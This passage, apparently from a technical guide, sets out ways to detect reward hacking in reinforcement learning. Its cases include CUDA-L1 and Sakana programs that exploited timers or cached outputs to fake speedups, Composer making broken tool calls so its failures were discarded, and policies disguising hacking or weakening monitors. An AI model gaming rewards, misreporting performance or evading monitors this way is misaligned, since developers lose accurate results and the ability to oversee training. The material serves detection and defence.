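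The breakdown by component often gives the best clue to where a fault lies. Suppose the reward, as in CHERRL, is a quality score plus 0.5 for one feature. If the feature becomes 20 percentage points more common while the quality score falls by 0.05, the total still rises by 0.05, and only the separate charts show that quality fell. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes a case at OpenAI in which the fault was in one component. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then trained further models on their outputs. A chart of the personality score could have led a reader to the affected answers, although the score would also have risen if the model were simply becoming nerdier.

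All these statistics need raw rewards. *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of another training library, RLinf, warns that the logged step reward is hard to read as real performance because the library divides it by episode length. Advantages hide the size of an error even more, since a lone outlier in a group of eight never gets an advantage above 2.65, however large the error. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, the machine-learning writer von Csefalvay argues that absolute reward values are meaningless under GRPO and that the distribution is what matters. That is true of the update, but the level also matters when looking for faults. If all eight sales in a group are counted twice, the rewards have no spread, and the fault shows only when they are compared with the price list.

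### The CUSUM rule

An engineer watching these charts needs a rule for how large a rise justifies a reading session. The simplest one, the Shewhart chart from factory quality control, compares each new value with a fixed limit and forgets the earlier ones. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, also catches small rises that persist:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k)

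Here x_t is the value for batch t, the baseline is its normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. Batches below baseline + k lower S, but never below zero, so a long run of such batches does not delay a later alarm.

Suppose 2 per cent of episodes normally earn the maximum reward, and the team sets k = 1 and h = 10:

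| Batch | Percentage at the maximum | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | +6 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | +12 | 20 |

The alarm triggers at the sixth batch. S was last at zero after the third batch, so the fourth batch is the natural place to start comparing episodes.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of such methods, give the general form, which shows where k comes from. Instead of x − baseline − k, they add the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is after the change than before it. If the values are normal with standard deviation σ, and the change raises their mean by δ, that logarithm is

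(δ / σ²) · (x − baseline − δ/2)

This is the rule above with k = δ/2, apart from the scale factor, so the allowance should be half the rise that the team wants to catch. For a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, k should be 1. S would then grow by an average of 1 per batch after the rise, and the alarm would go off after about 11 batches.

### False alarms and the cost of delay

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of measurements whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, too little to see by eye. A threshold of 2 on their scale triggers the alarm 60 observations after the change, while a threshold of 1 triggers a false alarm at observation 112.

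The software company SigmaXL publishes run lengths for a CUSUM chart with a common setting, k at half a standard deviation and h at five. That chart gives a false alarm about every 465 observations and takes about 10 to detect a rise of one standard deviation. A Shewhart chart with its limit at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 370 observations and takes about 44 to detect the same rise. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a jump of three standard deviations, so a team might run both.

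The settings k and h are multiples of the standard deviation, which shrinks as batches grow. If 2 per cent of episodes normally reach the maximum, the standard deviation of that percentage is 1.4 points in batches of 100 and 0.44 points in batches of 1,000. With the larger batches, k would be 0.22 (half a standard deviation) and h would be 2.2 (five standard deviations), and the alarm in the worked example would have sounded at the fourth batch instead of the sixth.

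False alarms also multiply with the number of charts. At one per 465 batches, a single chart produces between one and two in a run of 640 steps. A team that follows six statistics on each of 100 tasks has 600 charts and more than one false alarm per batch, and will soon ignore all of them. (Watching only for rises halves the number, since SigmaXL's figure counts alarms for falls as well.)

Raising the threshold delays detection only slightly. For a steady shift, Xie and colleagues show that the average delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If the shift is one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five batches to the delay. When an exploit spreads by reinforcement, the delay grows less than in proportion to the threshold, because each batch adds more to the running sum than the last. Suppose an exploit always earns the maximum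 reward and spreads as fast as the link-sending habit, starting from one episode in a thousand. Ignoring random variation, the rule with k = 1 and h = 10 triggers at update 36, when the exploit appears in 3 per cent of episodes. Doubling h to 20 delays the alarm only to update 40, when the share is 4.3 per cent.

In this example, S first becomes nonzero at update 25, when the exploit is already about ten times as common as at the start. The last update where S is zero is a good place to start reading episodes, but it is too late a checkpoint to restart from if the team decides to retrain.

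The documentation of the statistics company SAS lists three ways to choose h and k: by economic cost, run lengths or error probabilities. To choose by economic cost, a training team compares the hour or two it spends reading after a false alarm with the updates it must discard and repeat after a late one. On a large run, one discarded update may cost more than a reading session, in which case the team can accept a threshold that gives a false alarm every few days.

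### A baseline that moves

The mathematics assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution until the change. Training data satisfy neither condition, because earlier batches shape the policy that produces each new one, and honest learning raises the baseline. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar alarm to language models as they generate text and has the same problem. Its alarm score depends on what the model has already written, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured rather than derived from theory. A training team can measure it by running the rule on human-reviewed logs from earlier runs. Deng and colleagues plan to release their training logs with hacking labels for every step, which would let others test alarm rules on known exploits.

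When the share at the maximum rises, it is safer to raise the baseline only after someone has read episodes at the new level and found them sound. Using the average of the last ten batches as the baseline can hide a slow rise. That average lags behind the current value by 5.5 batches, so if the share rises by 0.5 points per batch, the current value stays 2.75 points above the baseline, and with k = 1 the alarm soon sounds. If the share rises by 0.1 points per batch, the gap is only 0.55 points, S keeps falling back to zero, and the share can climb from 2 per cent to 100 without an alarm. On pass-or-fail tasks, the team can also predict the baseline from the difficulty of the problems in each batch, which handles runs that move from easy problems to hard ones.

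A fault that was present from the first batch is already in the baseline, and none of these rules will find it.

### From finished policies to step-by-step logs

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the best-known early study of sudden shifts, looked at policies that had finished training. It used four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID epidemic response, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained policies on flawed proxy rewards and measured the true reward separately. They also varied the policies' capability, for example through network size or training length. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

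In some cases the decline was abrupt. One traffic task rewarded a high average speed where a side road joins a highway, although the aim was to keep journeys short. Smaller neural networks let cars from the side road merge, but networks above a certain size held them back so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. The researchers called such thresholds phase transitions and said they make safety monitoring difficult because they can't be predicted from the trend in smaller networks.

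They then tested whether detectors could identify the bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, which people had verified to be acceptable but not the best possible, and asked it to label other policies acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies came from small or medium-sized networks, which did reasonably well without exploiting the reward. The detectors measured how much a policy's choice of actions differed from the trusted policy's. None was reliable, partly because a much better policy also acts differently from a mediocre trusted one. On at least one task, each detector's area under the ROC curve was below 60 per cent, where guessing scores 50.

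By 2026, ordinary training software recorded much more than these detectors had. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models, lists the average reward, the average from each reward function and the average spread of rewards within groups among its logged metrics. A team could use these to spot a component that rises alone, but they are all averages. A team that also wants the maximum, the upper percentiles or the share of rewards at the ceiling has to make sure that its software logs them.

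Researchers have also begun to study the timing of reward hacking in its own right. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that blaming vague or fragile reward functions gives engineers little to act on beyond "make your rewards better", and proposes studying hacking as a matter of training dynamics. CHERRL and *SimHack* contribute to this research by measuring when hacking begins, which provides a reference for judging whether an alarm rule fires early or late.

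Other researchers doubt that summary statistics are enough. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) criticises monitoring the KL divergence from the starting policy, because it doesn't capture the direction of a change. A model can adopt a flattering tone, for instance, with almost no effect on the total divergence. The survey covers other methods, such as altering the model's outputs slightly to see whether the score depends on irrelevant features, or checking whether outputs have become outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

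Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for a signal that precedes any visible hacking. They describe a capability that models acquire while training on a flawed reward, which includes judging whether an answer is correct and predicting whether the flawed reward will accept it. A model that can do both could identify wrong answers that the reward would accept. If it has not yet produced many such answers, every chart in this section will still look normal.

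### Jump checks and clipping in CUDA-L1

CUDA-L1 used jumps in the reward to decide which programs to check and to limit their influence. Whenever the reward jumped significantly, Li and colleagues had a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, examine the new program for signs of cheating. They also kept a database of known hacks and added each new kind they found. For every check, the system gave DeepSeek-R1 the program and the three most similar cases from the database.

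DeepSeek-R1 identified reward hacking over 60 per cent of the time. Suppose 100 jumps in reward trigger a check, half of them are hacks, and the checker catches 30 of those 50 without flagging any legitimate program. Of the 70 programs it clears, 20 (29 per cent) are hacks. Li and colleagues don't report how often legitimate programs were wrongly flagged, so the real balance could be better or worse. The database should help most with variants of known hacks. The three nearest cases may have little to do with a new kind of hack, so a human reader is most useful there.

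As a second measure, Li and colleagues subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation, and clipped the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justify the limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant gain, but the clipped reward is measured in standard deviations, so the speedup that 1.5 corresponds to depends on how much the rewards vary.

The effect of clipping depends on which rewards are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. In the group described above, seven correct rewards run from 7 to 13, and an eighth is logged at 1,000 instead of 10. If the mean of 10 and the standard deviation of 2 come from earlier, correctly measured rewards, the seven normalise to values from −1.5 to 1.5, and the eighth is clipped from 495 to 1.5. GRPO's own normalisation, which CUDA-L1 applied after the smoothing, then gives an advantage of +1.24 to both the faulty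 episode and the best correctly measured one, and −1.59 to the worst. The faulty episode still gets too much credit, but the policy can again learn from the differences among the others.

If the mean and standard deviation come from the contaminated group itself, clipping has almost no effect. The error inflates the standard deviation, so the seven valid rewards cluster about 0.38 standard deviations below the mean, and clipping lowers the outlier from 2.65 to 1.5 standard deviations above it. GRPO's normalisation then restores the outlier to about 2.65. Li and colleagues write only that the mean and standard deviation come from "the reward distribution", so it is unclear how much clipping protected them.

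Clipping can also hide the outlier. If the log keeps only clipped values, the reward of 1,000 and the legitimate 13 are both recorded as 1.5. The maximum stays at 1.5 for the rest of the run, and the highest-reward episodes can't be ranked because they tie. A growing pile-up at 1.5 would still be visible, but policies that really improve also produce one when rewards are normalized with a fixed mean and standard deviation. Saving the raw reward next to the clipped one removes the problem and takes a few bytes per episode.

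### Real breakthroughs also arrive as jumps

Genuine progress can also be sudden enough to trigger these alarms. CUDA-L1's 64-fold speedup on the diagonal-matrix task was real, and any sensible alarm would have flagged it. The shape of the rise doesn't show whether the model has just found a skill or an exploit, because the growth equation of Rad and colleagues applies equally to both.

The team should therefore use an alarm only to select episodes for reading, not to judge them. With ten suspect episodes and ten comparison episodes per alarm, at five minutes each, ten alarms take about 17 hours to investigate. If eight of them turn out to be breakthroughs, the team has found two faults and learned how its policy made eight real advances, which it would probably want to know anyway.

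The alternative, cutting the reward automatically at every alarm, would penalize the eight breakthroughs along with the two faults. It would also make the alarm part of the reward, so training could find ways around it. An exploit that raised the reward slowly enough to stay under the threshold would have an advantage over one that raised it quickly. Deng and colleagues advise caution about interventions during training for this reason, because such interventions can push models to disguise their hacking.

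When the alarm triggers, the system can safely preserve evidence by itself, saving full records of the highest-reward episodes and keeping the checkpoints from before S became nonzero. Training can continue while someone reads the records, as long as they read them quickly, because at the growth rate in the earlier example a rare exploit doubles its share in about seven updates.

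## Checking rewards against an independent measurement

A measurement from outside the log can expose a fault that the alarm rules would miss because it was there from the first batch. If the shop's sales counter records every payment twice from the first day, the reward charts look normal, but comparing the counter with the bank statement reveals the error at once.

An independent measurement is a second measurement of the same outcome whose errors have different causes from those of the logged reward. If a dashboard, a weekly report and an accounting program all import the sales log, they are not independent of it, and a sale counted twice in the log is counted twice in all three. The bank statement is unaffected by page reloads, because a reload moves no money. But if an employee tests the checkout with a real card, the payment appears in both the sales log and the bank statement, and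 neither shows that there was no customer. An engineer therefore has to judge independence separately for each fault she is worried about.

### Repeating a measurement and changing the instrument

Let R1 be the logged reward of an episode and R2 a second reading of the same episode:

R1 = T + E1

R2 = T + E2

R1 − R2 = E1 − E2

Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true outcome T, so the engineer can detect a disagreement without knowing T. If the log shows 20 euros and the bank shows 10, the two errors differ by 10 euros. This difference does not show which reading is wrong. The log may have counted one payment twice, or the customer may have paid twice and the second payment may not have reached the bank yet.

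An error that both readings share cancels, just as T does. Each error is the sum of a shared part C and a separate part, so E1 = C + A1 and E2 = C + A2, and the gap between the readings is A1 − A2. If C is 10 and there are no other errors, both instruments read 20 for a sale of 10, so the gap is zero.

Repeating a measurement with the same instrument is the extreme case of a shared error. Random noise varies between readings, so comparing them reveals it, but a fault in the instrument affects every reading the same way and cancels out. CUDA-L1's repeated timings could therefore rule out flukes but could not expose the extra-stream error.

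Shared errors also make a high correlation between two readings hard to interpret. Suppose true revenue has a standard deviation of 3 euros and each reading's error has a standard deviation of 1 euro, so the variances are 9 and 1. If the errors are independent of each other and of true revenue, the covariance of the two readings is 9 and their correlation is 0.9. The engineer can then correctly estimate the log's error variance by subtracting the covariance from the log's total variance: 10 − 9 = 1. If the two instruments instead make identical errors, their readings always match, so comparing them can't reveal any error. The covariance is then 10, the correlation rises to 1, and the same calculation wrongly gives an error variance of zero.

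### CUDA-L1's revised speedups

The first version of the CUDA-L1 paper, from July 2025, shows how convincing such agreement can look. Li and colleagues trained their model on one type of GPU, the A100, and reported an average speedup of 17.7 over KernelBench's 250 tasks. Averages on five other types of GPU were between 13.9 and 19.0, and they took this as evidence that the gains carried over to other hardware. They also compared each program's output with the reference on 1,000 random inputs, up from five in earlier work. But neither check tested the timing code independently, because the runs on other GPUs used the same timing code and the extra inputs tested only the programs' output.

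On the paper's Hugging Face page, Li and colleagues give much lower averages:

| GPU | Average speedup, first version | Average speedup, revised |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17.8 | 2.39 |
| L40 | 16.5 | 3.12 |
| H20 | 13.9 | 2.37 |

The revised average over all 250 tasks is 3.12 and the median is 1.42. In the discussion on that page, an outside tester reports that he and others found serious benchmarking errors in every problem they examined. Some were timing errors, including errors in timing programs that use extra streams. Others were in the comparison, where some generated programs switched on speed settings that the standard software already offers, while the reference ran without them. The tester picked five problems at random and found speedups below 1.5 after removing these advantages.

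Li and colleagues replied that they had fixed the timing problem and added comparisons with stronger baselines, but did not say which change lowered the averages. The timing problem probably explains most of the drop, because the false 18-fold overall speedup they trace to extra streams is close to the average they first published.

### Where a second reading can come from

For the sales chatbot, the obvious independent source is the shop's accounts. Comparing daily totals can reveal an error but not its cause. If the log shows 10,100 euros and the bank 10,000, the difference could be ten duplicated sales or one large payment that never arrived. Totals can also hide errors, because a duplicated sale and a missing sale of the same size cancel out. Matching individual payments by order number avoids these problems and gives an independent measurement for each conversation.

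Some independent measurements arrive too late to serve as the reward in a fast training loop. For example, a checkout page may log a sale when the customer's bank authorises the payment, although the money moves two days later and occasionally never does. The settled payment is a better record of the outcome than the authorisation, but a team that released a new policy every five hours, as Cursor can, would have trained nine or ten versions before the payment settled. The team can still use settlement records to find out which of the policy's behaviours produced sales that were never paid.

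For code, a team can keep some tests hidden and never use them for rewards. A program that has stored the answers to the visible tests will pass those and fail the hidden ones. A genuine solution that mishandles an unusual input can also fail a hidden test, so someone still has to read the program to find out why it failed. Hidden tests also share errors with the visible ones if both come from the same faulty reference solution.

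A separate timer can check a speedup. In the example where the program did its work in a second stream, the GPU's own markers measured 0.5 milliseconds. A CPU clock, started before the call and stopped when the whole GPU had finished, would have shown a little over 10 milliseconds. But a second timer can't expose a program that has stopped doing the work, because both timers would measure its run accurately. The outside tester of CUDA-L1 described programs that saved their results during the warm-up runs, used them to pass the output check, and returned wrong results afterwards. To catch such programs, the evaluator has to check the output of the same run that it timed.

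People can provide a second measurement through spot checks if they look at the outcome itself. For example, a reviewer who opens the order list is using a different source from the sales counter. But human ratings of a chatbot's answers may not be independent of the reward if it comes from a model trained to predict such ratings, because the reviewer and the model may both give a high score to a confident but wrong answer.

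### Physical limits and KernelBench's repairs

Checking a logged time against the hardware's physical limits requires no second instrument. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100. The standard method takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the chosen number format, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds but can overlap with the arithmetic. The lower limit is therefore 0.14 milliseconds, and a shorter logged time means that something is wrong.

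The limit catches only large errors. If a program takes 0.5 milliseconds and a faulty timer records 0.2, the calculated speedup is two and a half times too large, but the recorded time is still physically possible. The engineer also has to calculate the limit from the work the task requires, which may be less than the work the reference does. In the diagonal-matrix task, CUDA-L1 used a legitimate shortcut that avoided almost all the arithmetic. With matrices of the size above, the shortcut mainly has to read one matrix and write another, which takes at least 0.02 milliseconds. An automatic check that assumed a full multiplication could wrongly reject this result as impossible.

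In KernelBench version 0.1, the maintainers published this guideline and repaired many of the tasks. Dozens of tasks had been so small that starting the program took up much of the measured time. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, ran in 0.013 milliseconds. If starting the program took 0.010 milliseconds of that, a program that did the remaining work twice as fast would finish in 0.0115 milliseconds, and the logged speedup would be 1.13 instead of 2. The maintainers enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, so the same improvement would now give a speedup of almost exactly 2. They aimed for between 1 and 15 milliseconds on every task in the first two levels.

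Other repairs dealt with tasks where a correct output proved little. METR's quality filters had removed 43 tasks, for example because the outputs hardly varied. Stanford Scaling Intelligence kept some of these because they reflect real use, repaired most of the others, and replaced a task only when it couldn't be repaired. In one kind of task, the last operation always produced ones, so a program could skip the calculation and return ones. In another, networks that process sequences carried their internal state from one call to the next. The repaired versions take the state as an input and return it as an output.

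The maintainers also added a tool that draws test inputs from several distributions, which can catch faults that more tests with normal inputs would miss. Suppose a program fails only when an input exceeds 10. Inputs from the standard normal distribution practically never do, so running 1,000 tests instead of five barely helps. About 1 per cent of lognormal inputs exceed 10, so one large test would probably expose the fault. The benchmark still uses normal inputs by default.

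These repairs don't cover every exploit on the maintainers' list. Some models called existing library functions instead of writing GPU code, or wrote new GPU code and never ran it. In both cases, the output was correct and the measured time was accurate, so measuring either again would give the same result, and finding these programs requires reading their code.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, members of the public provided the second measurement. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Sakana AI that searches for faster GPU programs. Existing language models propose four rewrites at a time. The system tests them, shows the models up to five correct programs in order of speed, and asks for a better one. The models' weights don't change, but a scoring error still spreads because a program with a falsely high speedup becomes an example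 for the next round. The system also archives successful programs and uses them as examples for related tasks.

Lange and colleagues reported programs that ran at least as fast as the originals on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup over all 250 was 1.34-fold, but some operations, including a diagonal-matrix multiplication, reached 50-fold or more. They released over 17,000 programs that they described as verified, so anyone could run them.

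Outside users re-ran programs for which Sakana AI had claimed large speedups and found them slower than the originals. Sakana AI then acknowledged faults in its evaluation code. The verification had relied on that code, so verifying a large number of programs did not protect against its errors.

The system also ran profilers, which record what the hardware does during a run, on each correct program and passed some of the results to the language models as advice. A profile can also serve as a check. If a program supposedly does a heavy job 50 times faster but its profile shows almost no computation, someone should inspect the program before reporting the speedup.

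The programs with the largest logged speedups are the ones to re-run first, because a few large errors can distort the average. If ten of 250 programs have a logged speedup of 100 but a true speedup of 1, the errors raise the average by about 4 and barely change the median.

### Which episodes to measure twice

The people who re-ran Sakana's programs chose ones with large speedups, while the tester of CUDA-L1 picked five problems at random. Random selection worked because the fault was common. If 82 of 250 programs exploit the timer, a random sample of five has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

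A team needs to measure both the highest-reward episodes and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier log of 100,000 episodes, 84 of the 100 artifacts were among the 219 episodes with rewards above 3. Measuring those 219 again with an instrument that does not share the fault would find all 84, but would give no information about the other 99,781. If the team also measures 300 of these at random and finds no disagreement, the usual 95 per cent upper limit for their fault rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent, so up to about 1,000 artifacts could remain. The real number is 16, but the team would need about 3,000 random measurements with no disagreement to bring the limit down to 100.

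Measuring random episodes also helps prevent false alarms. Because of the optimizer's curse, a team that measures only the highest-reward episodes will tend to find that the logged rewards are higher than the independent measurements, and may look for a fault that doesn't exist.

### When the choice of instrument decides the result

An apparent gain in reward can turn out to be a loss when checked against a second measurement. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports a small experiment in which a language model with half a billion parameters played Wordle, a game where the player guesses a hidden word and coloured tiles mark the correct letters. The flawed reward gave points for coloured tiles, so the model could earn more by collecting tiles than by finding the word.

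After seven failed attempts to teach the model this exploit by reinforcement learning, the experimenter trained it to imitate a scripted player that collected tiles. The strongest resulting policy solved 64.5 per cent of its games, up from 53 per cent before this training. A policy trained honestly solved 58 per cent. But the imitating policy's score on a measure that gives more credit for faster solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A team that watched only the share of solved games would have chosen this policy, which would be a mistake if the designers wanted speed.

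An earlier policy passed the experimenter's test for exploitation but failed when he repeated the test, and he withdrew it. The experiment used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Playing more games with the same policy would reduce the noise in its scores, but only new training runs can show whether the result recurs. The same limit applies to the experimenter's previous study, in which one training run could look like an improvement, a failure or a reversal depending on which instrument was used.

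The Wordle study also tried to estimate new policies' scores from the old policy's logged games, reweighting each game by how likely the new policy was to make the same moves. For a policy that had changed only slightly, the estimate was 0.397, and actual play gave 0.385 to 0.401. For every exploiting policy tested this way, the log contained practically no usable games, because the old policy almost never played like that. The same was nearly true for the best policy that improved without exploiting. The method could therefore show that a policy had changed a lot, but finding out whether the change was good requires running the new policy and measuring the outcome.

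### Stress-testing the evaluator

Sometimes no independent measurement is available, for instance when a language model judges open-ended answers. A team can then test whether changing something irrelevant changes the score. In CHERRL, the logged reward included a bonus of 0.5 for a planted feature such as self-praise. Deleting only the self-praise from an answer would lower the reward by 0.5 without making the answer worse. A team can test a timer in a similar way. If a program has to process twice as much data but the logged time stays the same, the timer is probably missing most of the work.

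Such a test changes the input but measures it with the same instrument. It can therefore expose a systematic error that repeating the measurement would miss, but only if the engineer thinks of the right change. She also has to make sure the change doesn't affect the true outcome. For example, cutting a friendly closing line from a medical answer might also remove a necessary warning.

The January 2026 revision of *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* reports a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent for stress tests on reinforcement learning episodes. About 78 of every 100 flagged episodes contained hacking, and the tests caught about 82 of every 100 episodes that did. The first version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same figures for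 a different method, a combination of six detectors, so it is hard to know how much of the result to credit to the stress tests.

The precision also depends on how many of the labelled episodes contained hacking, which the first version leaves unclear. It gives 2,156 both as the number of episodes that experts labelled and as the number of those without hacking. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking when at least three of their six detectors agreed. This method can mislabel an episode when several detectors make the same mistake. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular and do not use those episodes to measure accuracy.

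Two of the six detectors compare the logged reward with a separate measure of the true objective, such as purchases when the reward counts clicks. One of them raises an alarm when the correlation between the two falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Both detectors make an existing second measure easier to use, but neither works without one.

### Training on the second measurement

A team with a good second measurement may want to include it in the reward. This can help at first. Suppose 1 per cent of wrong programs pass the visible tests and 1 per cent pass the hidden ones, independently. If the reward requires passing both, only one wrong program in 10,000 receives it.

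Averaging the two results is much weaker. A wrong program that passes only the hidden tests gets a reward of 0.5. In a GRPO group where the other seven attempts get zero, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had passed both. The policy can now exploit errors in either measurement, where before it could exploit only one.

Once the hidden tests are part of the reward, they no longer provide independent evidence, even if programs must still pass the original tests too. Before the change, a growing gap between the two pass rates was evidence that programs were passing the original tests without being correct. Afterwards, training favours any program that passes both sets of tests, including one that exploits an error they share, so both pass rates can rise while the programs get worse.

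Even if a team uses the second measurement only to choose checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint's score tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), so the team should measure that checkpoint again on tests it didn't use to choose it.

It is therefore worth keeping one measurement out of both the reward and the selection, although even that measurement may become unreliable. In preliminary experiments, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a deception probe, which looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Training against the probe sometimes weakened the monitor too. Before relying on a held-out measurement, a team should test it on recent episodes whose true outcomes are known by other means.

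## Logging faults that produce no high-reward episode

All the checks so far start from a logged reward, which an engineer ranks, charts or compares with a second measurement. But a policy can also gain by avoiding a penalty, in which case the episodes that matter have ordinary rewards or are missing from the log. *Censoring* means dropping some episodes from the log, so they never receive a reward, and a policy can learn to get its likely failures dropped.

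### Two exploits in Composer

Composer, the coding model that Cursor trains partly on live users' reactions, calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a terminal command. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

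In the second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits to the user's code, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by not editing. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it could not simply penalise every question. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rare edits became, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

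This is the company's own account. It includes a chart of the editing rate over time but doesn't report how common the broken calls were, how long either exploit lasted or how many users it affected. The only percentages, which don't measure either exploit, come from a test of an improved Composer 1.5, in which edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and responses came 10.3 per cent faster.

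Reading the highest-reward episodes probably would not have revealed either problem, because the broken calls were missing from the training data and the clarifying questions, though present, received unremarkable rewards.

### How a discarded attempt gains probability

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the policy has a 0.3 chance of solving a hard task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded attempt counts as 0 because it produces no update.

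On the hard task, seven in ten honest attempts earn a negative reward and make a valid call less likely next time, while the other three make it more likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever probability valid calls lose goes to the alternatives, including broken calls. When the policy tries another valid approach and fails, training makes that approach less likely too, but it never makes a broken call less likely. Broken calls can therefore become more common even though no episode reinforced them, and a reader won't find an episode in the log that taught the policy to make them.

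If success gives a reward of *a*, failure gives −*b*, and a discarded attempt gives 0, an honest attempt has a lower expected reward than a discarded one when the chance of success is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). With rewards of +1 and −1, that threshold is 50 per cent. A task that the policy solves 90 per cent of the time has an expected reward of +0.8, so the policy keeps attempting it. This is why the broken calls appeared on the hard tasks.

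Cursor deliberately uses the same arithmetic in Tab, its code-completion model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so showing nothing earns more on average when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. This suits Tab users, because unwanted suggestions are distracting. In Composer, however, a user who asks for a change and gets a broken tool call still needs the change.

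Subtracting a group average, as GRPO does, weakens the incentive without removing it. If the average covers only the attempts that survive the filter, honest attempts score zero relative to it on average, the same as discarded ones. But the policy can often predict midway how an attempt will turn out. Suppose half the attempts on the hard task reach a point from which 10 per cent succeed, and the other half a point from which 50 per cent succeed. The average reward is still −0.4, but the attempts that are going badly average −0.8, which is 0.4 below the group, so the policy does better by breaking them off. The average of the remaining attempts then rises to 0. On a task where the chance of success varies more gradually between attempts, the next-worst attempts would now fall below the average, and the policy would do better by breaking those off too.

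### A rising score from fewer solved tasks

Censoring also distorts the team's reports. Take 100 tasks, half of which the policy solves 90 per cent of the time and half 30 per cent of the time, and let it learn to get its attempts at the hard ones discarded:

| Share of hard tasks discarded | Episodes in the log | Logged success rate | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 60 |
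| Half | 75 | 70% | 52.5 |
| Nine in ten | 55 | 85% | 46.5 |
| All | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The logged success rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent while the policy solves a quarter fewer tasks. Every reward in the log is correct, so even a perfect instrument would give the same rewards for the logged episodes. The share of episodes at the maximum reward rises smoothly, much as it does when a policy is really improving. Someone reading the top episodes would find 45 good solutions to easy tasks.

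### Experiments with unfinished answers

A version of this problem occurs in language-model training when developers limit the length of an answer, because an answer that reaches the limit has no final result to check. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, warns that penalising such answers adds noise, since sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long. One remedy is to leave these answers out of the update, but the policy can then avoid a penalty by writing until it reaches the limit.

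The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three treatments on a model with seven billion parameters. The limit was about 8,000 tokens, and in a similar run about 40 per cent of answers hit it at the start. A group of ten attempts, with three correct answers, three wrong ones and four unfinished ones, shows how the treatments differ under GRPO:

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if unfinished | Average advantage of finished answers |
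|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 | +0.44 |
| Count in the group average, but give no update | +1.53 | −0.65 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Leave out entirely | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first treatment rewards finishing and penalises not finishing, the second only rewards finishing, and the third does neither. The third penalises a wrong answer more than an unfinished one.

When the researchers left out unfinished answers entirely, accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but overall accuracy fell and the share of unfinished answers grew steadily. They say this appears to be a form of reward hacking. The middle treatment gave intermediate results. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cuts off few answers, all three policies were equally accurate, so the rise in accuracy among finished answers did not mean the model had become better at solving the problems. The researchers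 decided to score unfinished answers as failures, which also taught the model to use fewer tokens.

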